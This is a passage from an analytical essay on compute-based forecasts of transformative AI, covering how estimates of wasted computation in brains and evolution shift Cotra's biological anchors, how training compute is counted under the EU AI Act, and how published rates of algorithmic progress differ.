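(4.4 ÷ 5.5)^7 ≈ 0.21

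With 20 steps the share would be about 1%, and with hundreds it would be practically zero. Our history therefore can't have included very many hard steps.

But the timing of evolutionary steps shows very little about how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks and we hear only about those who succeed. A lock that takes a million years on average would seem no harder than one that takes ten hours, because everyone we hear about opened both within the hour. Similarly, a single evolutionary step could have been arbitrarily unlikely, and we couldn't tell from the dates.

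A rerun of evolution might overcome bad odds with less computation by running for longer than by repeating the whole history. With six hard steps, running one Earth ten times as long makes success a million times more likely, while running ten separate Earths makes it only ten times more likely. If the odds of success were one in 10^20, a run about 2,000 times longer would be roughly enough with six hard steps, but it would have to be about 5 million times longer with three. Erdil combined this with Hanson's model of how rare civilisations are, and Ahuja and Schmidt report his conclusion that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

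Erdil also gives an argument for making no correction. Hard steps should be about 300 million years apart on average, so if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose in the last 10 million years, there was probably no hard step among them. The same premise would shrink the anchor. If fewer than 10 million members of the human lineage were alive at any time, and each brain performed at most 10^15 FLOP/s, their brains performed at most about 3 × 10^36 FLOP over those 10 million years. But that much compute would be enough only for a team that could already build something like an early ape's brain.

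### How far off the anchor could be

Nobody can estimate the useful part of evolution's computation to within a few orders of magnitude. Excluding wasted computation could plausibly lower the total by anywhere from a few orders of magnitude to 18. Luck could raise it by as many as six, by Erdil's estimate, and including a detailed environment for every worm would raise it by nearly eight.

The errors probably make the estimate too high, at least for the amount a good research team would need. Such a team could test its creatures briefly, reward intelligence directly and use gradients wherever possible. It could also choose an environment that takes little compute to simulate, so it would need most of the extra compute Sempere describes only if nothing simpler worked. The team would find it harder to avoid depending on luck, because copying evolution's method might fail at a step that happened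 to succeed on Earth. These considerations support treating 10^41 FLOP as a soft upper bound, an amount that would probably suffice though less might do, rather than as a central estimate.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that engineers could reduce the computation enough to make rerunning evolution practical. They suggested that computer scientists study which artificial environments are best for evolving intelligence, and how much computation those environments need. Such experiments could directly measure some of the possible reductions, at least for animals as simple as worms.

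## What removing waste does to the forecast

If much of biology's computation was wasted, a forecast based on it comes down only if engineers can avoid the waste too. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of Cotra's report, makes the condition explicit:

R = (C / w) × k

C is the number of operations in the biological process, and w is the waste factor. The engineering overhead, k, is the number of operations engineers would use for each useful operation in the biological process. R is the compute the engineers would need.

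Suppose a brain spends 10^12 operations on a task and only 10^9 of them are useful, so w is 1,000. The best program that engineers can write takes 10^13 operations, so R is 10^13 and k is 10,000 operations for each useful one. Neuroscientists then discover that only 10^8 of the brain's operations were useful. This raises w to 10,000, but the program still takes 10^13 operations, so k rises to 100,000 and R stays the same. The discovery lowers R only if it helps someone write a program that takes fewer operations.

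### Why the two factors are hard to separate

Cotra mostly estimated the ratio k/w without estimating k and w separately. Her ratio is 1,000 for the lifetime anchor, 1 for the evolution anchor, and 10 for the speed of a brain-sized model. For the last of these, she did roughly separate k and w.

Cotra based the ratio of 1,000 largely on comparisons of how much experience people and AI systems need. Besides GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading, she cited OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota and trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar, which trained on 10,000. She also used Christiano's finding that human artefacts typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She described her choice of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary.

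These comparisons set everything the machine does against everything the brain does, so they already include the brain's waste. If a forecaster keeps the ratio of 1,000 and divides by a waste factor of 100, R falls from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP without any new evidence about what engineers can build. To match the original evidence, the forecaster would have to raise k from 1,000 to 100,000, which brings R back to 10^27 FLOP.

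Steven Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the ratio should be well below 1. He thinks Carlsmith's estimate already accounts for the inefficiency of human technology because it expresses the brain's work in FLOP. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying the estimate by another 1,000 because human artefacts use more energy would count the same inefficiency twice.

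His argument works against the energy comparison, but it doesn't account for the extra data. Byrnes deals with that by assuming that researchers will discover the brain's learning algorithm, which would learn from about as much experience as a person does. Programmers could then implement the algorithm without simulating neurons. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine might replace a ring of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around itself repeatedly.

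In the formula, this is a large w with a small k. It reasonably describes what could happen after such a discovery, but Byrnes also assumes that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works. The low requirement therefore applies to the year of the discovery, and it would lower the 2020 requirement only if a good team could have made the discovery within a few years.

### From orders of magnitude to years

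If k stays the same, removing waste brings forward the date at which a project can afford R by

years saved = log10(w) ÷ g

where g is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year. A quantity that doubles or halves every T years contributes about 0.30/T to g. In Cotra's model, falling prices therefore contribute 0.12, and rising spending contributes 0.15 from 2025 to 2040. Algorithmic progress contributes 0.09 to 0.15, based on the halving times of 2 to 3.5 years that *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports for her anchors.

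The total is 0.36 to 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, so removing a waste factor of 1,000 brings the forecast date forward by seven or eight years.

| Growth assumption | Orders of magnitude a year | Years saved if w = 10 | Years saved if w = 1,000 | Years saved if w = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the XPT tournament | 0.30 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Cotra, 2025 to 2040 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 2 to 3 | 7 to 8 | 12 to 14 |
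| Round number for comparison | 0.50 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Recent growth, from Epoch AI's data | 1.03 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Superforecasters are people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Those in the tournament expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but much slower growth in spending, which they thought would double every 8.4 years.

The last row uses the growth rate of 10.7 times a year from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. *Takeoff speeds update* gives a similar rate, about 12 times a year, for updating Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which had assumed 2.5 times. Much of the difference from Cotra's rate comes from better algorithms, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. At these rates, a thousandfold error in estimating waste changes the forecast date by only three years.

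Growth may not stay constant. If the cost of a training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it would reach Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP around 2042, assuming the US economy grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020. After that, g falls to between 0.22 and 0.28, and removing a waste factor of 1,000 moves the forecast 11 to 14 years earlier.

Growth could also speed up. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE kept Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement but added the effect of AI automating research. In such models, growth accelerates as the requirement gets closer, so removing the last few orders of magnitude saves less time than the formula implies.

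### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor's raw count of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2020, and GPT-4's training run used about 20 times as much compute. Even the final median of 10^28 FLOP becomes affordable before 2030 under Cotra's growth assumptions, so a discount for waste can make the forecast only a few years earlier.

Discounting an anchor for waste also moves more of its distribution into the range that Cotra ruled out or marked down because companies could already afford that much compute. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^27 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Her cut then removes 27% of the probability and leaves a median of 10^28 FLOP, close to her own results. If the centre moves to 10^24 FLOP because of an extra discount of 1,000 times for waste, the cut removes 62% and the median after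 the cut falls only to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

She treated lost probability as a reason to find an anchor less credible, so a larger discount should also reduce this anchor's 5% weight. Byrnes would object that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered, however little compute it would need. That is a fair reply, but the date then depends on when someone discovers the algorithm, which the operation count can't help predict.

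### The neural network and genome anchors

For the neural network anchors, biology determines only the size of the model. In the medium-horizon version, running the model for one subjective second takes 10^16 FLOP. The full training run takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 3 × 10^18 times as much, because of how much experience a network needs when it is trained with 2020 methods.

A discount on the brain's speed still has a large effect, because Cotra's formula, F × H × K × P^α, includes both the model's compute per subjective second (F) and its number of parameters (P), which she estimates from F. If both fall by a factor of w, training compute falls by

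w × w^0.8 = w^1.8

With w = 1,000, the model has about 3 × 10^11 parameters and training takes about 250,000 times less compute. If the brain's useful work needs fewer operations but just as many stored connections, the parameter count P stays the same and training takes only 1,000 times less compute.

The table shows how a waste factor of 1,000 changes every anchor if k stays the same. For the evolution anchor, the factor applies to all nervous systems. The figures don't include the cut for amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which is why the lifetime anchor starts at 10^27.

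| Anchor | Median before (FLOP) | Median after (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 10^29 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 4 × 10^32 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^38 |

The medium-horizon anchor matters most for the headline date because it has the largest weight, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the forecast barely changes without the other anchors. With Cotra's trends in price and spending, and requirements that halve every three years, its median compute requirement becomes affordable around 2046. A waste factor of 1,000 brings this forward to about 2030, or to about 2037 if the parameter count stays the same. Waste in the brain could therefore change the forecast by more than a decade if engineers could build the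 smaller model without extra overhead.

The short-horizon result suggests that this is too generous. After the discount, the short-horizon estimate is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, only about twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It also falls within the range to which Cotra assigned less probability in 2020 because companies could afford such a run and had an enormous incentive to try one.

She had a similar problem with the genome anchor even without a discount. By its logic, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP should have been enough to train a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. That would have cost a few million dollars, yet nobody had done it. A discount for waste would lower the estimate further, making it harder to explain why no such model existed.

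The horizon length, H, can matter as much as the waste. H is a million times larger in the long version than in the short one, which changes training compute by as much as a waste factor of about 2,000 in the brain would. Cotra considered long horizons because a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

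If a test could show the difference in an hour rather than a year, H would fall by a factor of nearly 9,000. OpenAI Five is some evidence that a short horizon can be enough. Its horizon was about two minutes, while a game of Dota lasts around 20, but it beat strong human players because its excellent short-term tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

Training might also mix short and long tasks. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data covers the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder covers tasks ten times longer, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case. Nobody knew which share was realistic, and a better count of the brain's useful operations wouldn't settle that question.

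### The evolution anchor

The formula for years saved stops working in the last years of the century, because the compute budget in Cotra's model almost stops growing. The price of compute reaches its floor around 2070, when a dollar buys 10^23 FLOP. By 2100, 1% of a US economy growing at 3% a year is about $2.2 trillion, which buys 2 × 10^35 FLOP. The evolution anchor's median requirement has fallen to 10^36 FLOP by then, about five times what that money buys.

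Suppose a forecaster finds a waste factor of 100,000, which lowers the 2020 requirement from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36. If algorithmic progress continues as before, the median becomes affordable between 2047 and 2055, depending on how quickly requirements halve. Without the reduction, it would not become affordable this century.

The effect on the whole forecast is much smaller, because the anchor has a weight of only 10%. If its distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and requirements halve every three years until they have fallen by the full five orders, the discount raises the share of the distribution that is affordable from 13% to 44% in 2050 and from 45% to 81% in 2100. At a 10% weight, this raises the overall probability of transformative AI by about three percentage points in 2050 and four in 2100.

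In Epoch AI's summary, the original probabilities are 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. The curve rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year around 2050, so three extra points move the median about two years earlier. After 2052 the rise averages 0.6 points a year, so four extra points near 2100 move the forecast at least six years earlier, and probably many more, because the curve is nearly flat by then.

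Cotra was reluctant to lower the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude, partly because it would then fall below the long-horizon anchor's 10^38 FLOP. This seemed strange to her because the evolution anchor assumes search methods that work less well than the gradient methods researchers already use. A forecaster who believes in a discount of five orders of magnitude has largely given up that assumption, and might do better to move some weight from the evolution anchor to the neural network anchors.

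### Counting the same saving twice

Those results assume that the discount and later algorithmic progress remove different operations, but they may well remove the same ones. Cotra's model already lowers the evolution requirement by a factor of 100,000 by 2100. If the waste factor, also 100,000, describes inefficiencies that researchers will remove over the century, the requirement in 2100 is 10^36 whether or not the forecaster applies the discount. Dividing by the factor twice, once for the discount and once for progress, would wrongly give 10^31.

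Suppose the savings overlap completely and researchers already had all of them in 2020. The median requirement then stays at 10^36 FLOP from 2020 onward, and the budget doesn't reach it by 2100, even though the discount seemed to bring the date to around 2050.

Cotra sets a separate limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor, which partly guards against this error. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her view that an anchor that already predicts a low requirement should also predict that further reductions will be difficult. Her limit is two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor (10^28 FLOP) and five for the evolution anchor (10^41 FLOP). A straight line between them gives a limit of just under four orders for a requirement of 10^36 FLOP. A forecaster who removes five orders of waste from the evolution anchor should therefore lower the limit on future progress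 by about one order. The straight line is only a guess, but keeping the full five-order limit assumes that removing waste leaves researchers with just as much to improve.

Shorter horizons raise the same problem. Cotra thought that human feedback, imitation of experts and breaking long tasks into short steps could reduce H. But she expected researchers to need years to develop these methods, and found horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her model leaves out this change, and she noted that a more accurate one would give short horizons more probability over time. Adding the improvement year by year would fix the omission, but subtracting all of it from the 2020 requirement would make the early dates too optimistic.

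### When to estimate waste separately

Estimating w and k separately can make a forecast less precise. Suppose their errors are independent of each other and of the error in C, with standard deviations of one order of magnitude for C, two for w and two for k. The standard deviation of R is then

√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 orders of magnitude

At Cotra's growth rates, that is seven or eight years in either direction.

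Suppose a forecaster has direct evidence about the ratio k/w, such as how many lifetimes of data AI systems need, and knows the ratio to within two orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of R then falls to √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much of the brain's activity was useful.

Estimating w and k separately is better only if their combined error is smaller than the error in the ratio. If the ratio is uncertain by 2.5 orders of magnitude, R is uncertain by 2.7. Measuring w to within half an order reduces the uncertainty in R to 2.3 orders if k is uncertain by two. But if k is also uncertain by 2.5 orders, even a perfect measurement of w leaves the uncertainty in R at 2.7.

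The errors probably aren't independent, either. In the example at the start of this section, discovering that more of the brain's operations were useless raised w and k by the same factor. If the errors in w and k have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is uncertain by only 0.9 orders of magnitude and R by 1.3. Treating the errors as independent would more than double the apparent uncertainty.

Most of the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast would remain even if someone measured waste perfectly. She said on the AXRP podcast that the model's estimates of the compute needed span about 22 orders of magnitude. If this range covers four standard deviations, and waste contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of two orders, removing that error would narrow the range to about 20 orders. For the neural network anchors, where an error in the brain's speed counts almost twice, removing it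 would narrow the range to about 17.

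## Counting useful operations in real training runs

Engineers have the source code for their training runs, which nobody has for a brain, so they can work out how many operations a model's design requires and compare that with the number the chips perform. The design serves as the reference algorithm, and any operations beyond those it requires count as overhead. Regulators make a similar distinction when they decide which operations a company has to report.

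### Model and hardware utilization

Every AI chip has a peak speed, the FLOP/s it would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In their 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model, Chowdhery and colleagues introduced a measure called model FLOP utilization, the share of the peak that goes into operations the model itself requires.

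*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines those operations as the ones in a single forward and backward pass, whatever the hardware or the implementation. The forward pass produces the network's guess, and the backward pass calculates how to adjust each parameter. A dense language model uses all its parameters on every token. Its forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and its backward pass about 4, or 6 in total. With 70 billion parameters, that is

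6 × 7 × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token

Suppose the run processes 1,000 tokens a second for each chip, and each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, like Nvidia's H100. Model utilization is then

(4.2 × 10^11 × 1,000) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 42%

Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Engineers can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, so the run performs 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. At the same 1,000 tokens a second, hardware utilization is about 57%, but the extra operations don't improve the model.

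The two measures are related by

model utilization = (required operations ÷ operations performed) × (operations performed ÷ peak capacity)

In the example, 42% is 75% of 57%. The 75% is the share of performed operations that were useful, which corresponds to a waste factor of 1.33. The 57% is hardware utilization, the share of time the arithmetic units were busy. It doesn't affect the waste factor, because idle chips cost money but perform no operations.

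Hardware utilization can make a slower run look better. Suppose the engineers find a way to store all the activations, which raises the speed to 1,100 tokens a second. Hardware utilization drops from 57% to 47%, even though training finishes sooner. Model utilization rises from 42% to 47%, so the faster run correctly scores higher.

Whether recomputation is waste depends on the definition. On chips without enough memory for the activations, the run would fail if engineers simply removed it. Recomputation is counted as overhead in model utilization because a machine with more memory could skip it.

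Engineers can also recompute only some of the activations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives about 1 + s/6h as the ratio of hardware to model operations for its selective method, where s is the length of each text passage in tokens and h is the width of the network. With passages of 4,096 tokens and a width of 8,192, the ratio is 1.08, so the overhead falls from 33% to 8%.

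### Which operations the law counts

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it is among the most capable and could pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate a model's training compute. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

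Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they may leave out recomputed activations. This exception can decide a model's legal status. For example, training the 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens requires 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With full recomputation, the chips perform 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

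Developers can calculate this from the model's design, as 6 × parameters × tokens. They can also multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed per chip and the utilization. The annex calls the utilization "GPU utilisation", but a developer who wants to exclude recomputation has to use model utilization, because the hardware figure of 57% includes the recomputed operations.

Failed and exploratory runs don't count if they improve the model only through what the researchers learn from them. Evaluations of the finished model don't count either. The computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, counts unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer couldn't have picked the best 10 without the other 90.

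This approach counts a rejected sample as useful because the selection depended on it, but it doesn't count a failed experiment, even if the experiment led the researchers to the method that worked. The distinction is practical, since nobody could say how much of a laboratory's earlier research went into a particular model.

The rules for later fine-tuning depend on who does it. Further training by the original developer counts toward the same model's total, even after release. Another company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the example model, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. If another company adds the same amount, it takes on no new duties under this criterion, because the addition is less than a third of the original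 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A company that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so the limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In the example, this lowers the fine-tuning allowed from about 6.7 trillion tokens to about 80 billion.

### How other counts compare

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, recommends many of the same exclusions. It leaves out recomputation because this saves memory without making the model more capable. It also leaves out discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. For a first rough estimate, it accepts multiplying chip-days by peak speed without correcting for utilization. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that gives 2 ×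 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the required operations.

Epoch AI estimates training compute from outside the companies. Its estimates cover the final training run, including pre-training and the post-training that follows. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into money by dividing the total by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour at an assumed model utilization, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip.

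| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Denain and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, through model utilization |
| Failed or exploratory runs | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded from the final run |
| Private synthetic data | Included, with rejected samples | No rule | Excluded from the final run |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Included | Only the best variant reported in each period, such as six months | Included |
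| Permitted error | 30% | Approximations of up to 5% in total | No fixed limit |

The Commission allows a generous 30% margin of error. For a reported total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, that is 2.5 × 10^24, enough to take the true total past the threshold. Even so, outsiders may find it hard to stay within the margin. In one of the annex's examples, training a billion-parameter language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If actual utilization were 30%, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^23. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what was driving the growth of training compute.

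The Commission and the Forum also count all operations equally, regardless of precision. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, the reported total doesn't change, although each operation takes less work. But utilization can change, because the chip's peak speed is higher at low precision. For the H800, a chip similar to the H100, Denain and Wu use peak speeds of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.513 × 10^15 at 8 bits. At 1,000 tokens a second, the switch would lower the model utilization of the example run from 42% to 28%.

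Legal counts can also exclude useful computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count the larger model's training, even though the small model may owe most of its ability to that training. Developers also don't have to count the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during later training. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Reported totals therefore leave out a larger share of the computation behind a model than they used to.

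### Waste that utilization misses

Model utilization counts every operation in the design as useful. But engineers can often prune a trained network, deleting a large share of its parameters with little loss of accuracy. If half the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model could be pruned, each forward pass would need about 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token instead of 1.4 × 10^11. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a chip that can't skip the deleted parameters multiplies by zero instead.

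It doesn't follow that half the training was wasted. Engineers usually choose which parameters to delete after training, so the argument relies on hindsight, as the deletion test does. A network that started with 35 billion parameters might have ended up less accurate. Under the best-known definition, the extra parameters were wasted only if a good team could have trained the smaller network to the same standard from the start.

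Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of these operations during training. Each of their main layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 20 billion per token. It needs 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and using all 400 billion parameters in the formula for dense models would give a figure 20 times too high. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating training compute for complex architectures.

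The experts that the router doesn't select for a token take up memory but perform no operations on it, so they waste none. Chips can still sit idle if each holds different experts and the router sends most tokens to a few experts. This lowers utilization, even though the design may need far fewer operations than a dense one.

For example, suppose the mixture-of-experts model learns as much from each token as the dense 70-billion-parameter model, but reaches a model utilization of only 20%. It processes about 1,650 tokens a second per chip, compared with 1,000 for the dense model at 42%. It would finish training in about 60% of the time with less than a third of the operations, so someone who compared only utilization would choose the wrong model.

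Reinforcement learning can waste operations in another way. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Some common methods compare each attempt with the average score for the same problem, so they learn nothing when all the attempts score the same. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, it fails all eight with a probability of

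0.99^8 ≈ 92%

At least 92% of the groups of attempts at such problems would therefore teach it nothing. The team could save computation by skipping problems that are too hard, but identifying them takes some attempts.

Model utilization counts the operations in failed attempts as useful. The Commission's reasoning about rejected samples suggests that developers should include them as well. Denain and Wu assume a much lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pre-training because generating attempts keeps the arithmetic units less busy than ordinary training does, not because some attempts fail. They use 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix, so the figure is rough.

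### Research compute and final runs

The largest exclusion is probably the research before a final run. Companies test ideas at small scale, generate data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went into the final runs of released models. They took the R&D totals for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from documents for their January 2026 stock market listings, and used Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI.

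| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent between four and ten dollars on total R&D compute for each dollar spent on final runs. The exact shares spent on final runs are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%. Epoch AI describes its figures for OpenAI as quite uncertain because they rely on press reports of projected spending.

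More recent data from a larger company doesn't separate out the final training runs. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

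Final training runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with more failed jobs and more waiting between runs. OpenAI's final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending. If its other R&D work had half the utilization of the final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the operations.

Whether the experiments were wasteful depends on what the researchers knew. A company that had known all the results in advance could have skipped most of the experiments, but no company had that knowledge. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the leaders should be able to copy what works and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

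The exclusion also affects comparisons with biology. Cotra's requirement covers only the training run. If her model's budget also had to cover experiments, and these raised the cost four- to tenfold, a run would become affordable about one and a half to three years later at the growth rates she assumed for 2025 to 2040. But her evolution anchor includes every lineage that died out. Those animals resemble the Commission's rejected samples more than its failed experiments, because natural selection needed variants to reject and no researcher carried over lessons from the failures. Published training totals leave out most failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the evolution anchor, which includes nearly all of them.

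### Efficient runs of inefficient algorithms

These measures are workable because they take the algorithm as given. If full search is the reference algorithm, a chess program that never prunes could run its chips near their peak speed, and all its evaluations would count as useful.

The formula for model operations is also based on the textbook method of multiplying matrices. Suppose engineers instead used Strassen's method, which needs 49 multiplications instead of 64, on blocks so large that the extra additions hardly mattered. Chips working at 90% of their peak would then have a model utilization of 118%, because they would perform fewer operations than the formula counts.

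The legal threshold has the same limitation. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and as algorithms improve, models trained with the same 10^25 FLOP become more capable. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the limit dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it.

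Nobody can calculate a brain's model utilization because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. Even if neuroscientists discovered the algorithm, the utilization figure would measure only how efficiently the brain runs it. A forecaster would still need to know whether engineers could get the same abilities from an algorithm that needs less computation.

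## Whether operation counts track progress in AI

An exact count of operations can still be a poor guide to what a model is able to do, because some algorithms get more out of each operation than others. To compare two algorithms, researchers pick a score on some test, find how much compute each algorithm needs to reach it, and divide:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

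Suppose a 2020 method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach the score and a 2024 method needs 10^20. The gain is 10, so a training run of 10^22 FLOP with the 2024 method counts as 10^23 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. This conversion is valid only if the gain measured at one score also applies at others. It often doesn't, which is one reason published rates of progress disagree.

### Published rates

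Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, the computer vision study that found a 44-fold saving. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her account of it. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. On a curve fitted to the six results, the compute needed to match AlexNet halves every 16 months.

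Cotra also looked at mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months for 21 years, so the software became nearly 700,000 times faster. She also used Christiano's summary of a 2013 survey by Grace, which covered progress in six areas of computing. The summary put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

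She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed for a fixed test such as image recognition, but nobody can check whether a new idea reduces the compute needed for a transformative model when no such model exists. Halving that compute might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but Epoch AI later estimated much faster progress for 2020 to 2025 than she had assumed.

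| What the rate describes | Time to halve the compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Mixed integer programs, 1996 to 2017 (running time) | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Grace's six areas, in Christiano's summary | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
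| Epoch AI's estimate, 2020 to 2025 | 7.6 months | 3 times |

Over ten years, the slowest rate in the table gives a gain of about 7 and the fastest a gain of about 59,000.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the difference comes from the level of performance. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that measured rates vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already found most of the simple savings, while there was still a lot to improve at the frontier of AI.

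The size of the training run can have a similar effect. When researchers train language models of one design with more and more compute, the error in predicting the next word usually falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. A simple version is

error = (a ÷ C)^α

where C is the training compute, and a and α depend on the method. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the error by 11%. If two methods have the same α, the ratio between the compute they need is the same at every level of error. A new method with a higher α has an advantage that grows with the size of the run.

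For example, suppose α is 0.050 for the old method and 0.055 for the new one. Each time the new method gets ten times as much compute, the old one needs 10^1.1, or 12.6 times as much, to match it. The efficiency gain therefore rises by 26% with every tenfold increase, so a gain of 2 in a 10^18 FLOP experiment becomes a gain of 10 in a 10^25 FLOP run. Testing new ideas only on small models would miss most of this progress, while applying the large-run figure to small models would exaggerate it.

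The choice of the old model matters too. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made this point about an estimate that was higher than earlier ones. Some of the models in that comparison, such as xAI's Grok 3, probably reached their scores by using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model looks very efficient next to them.

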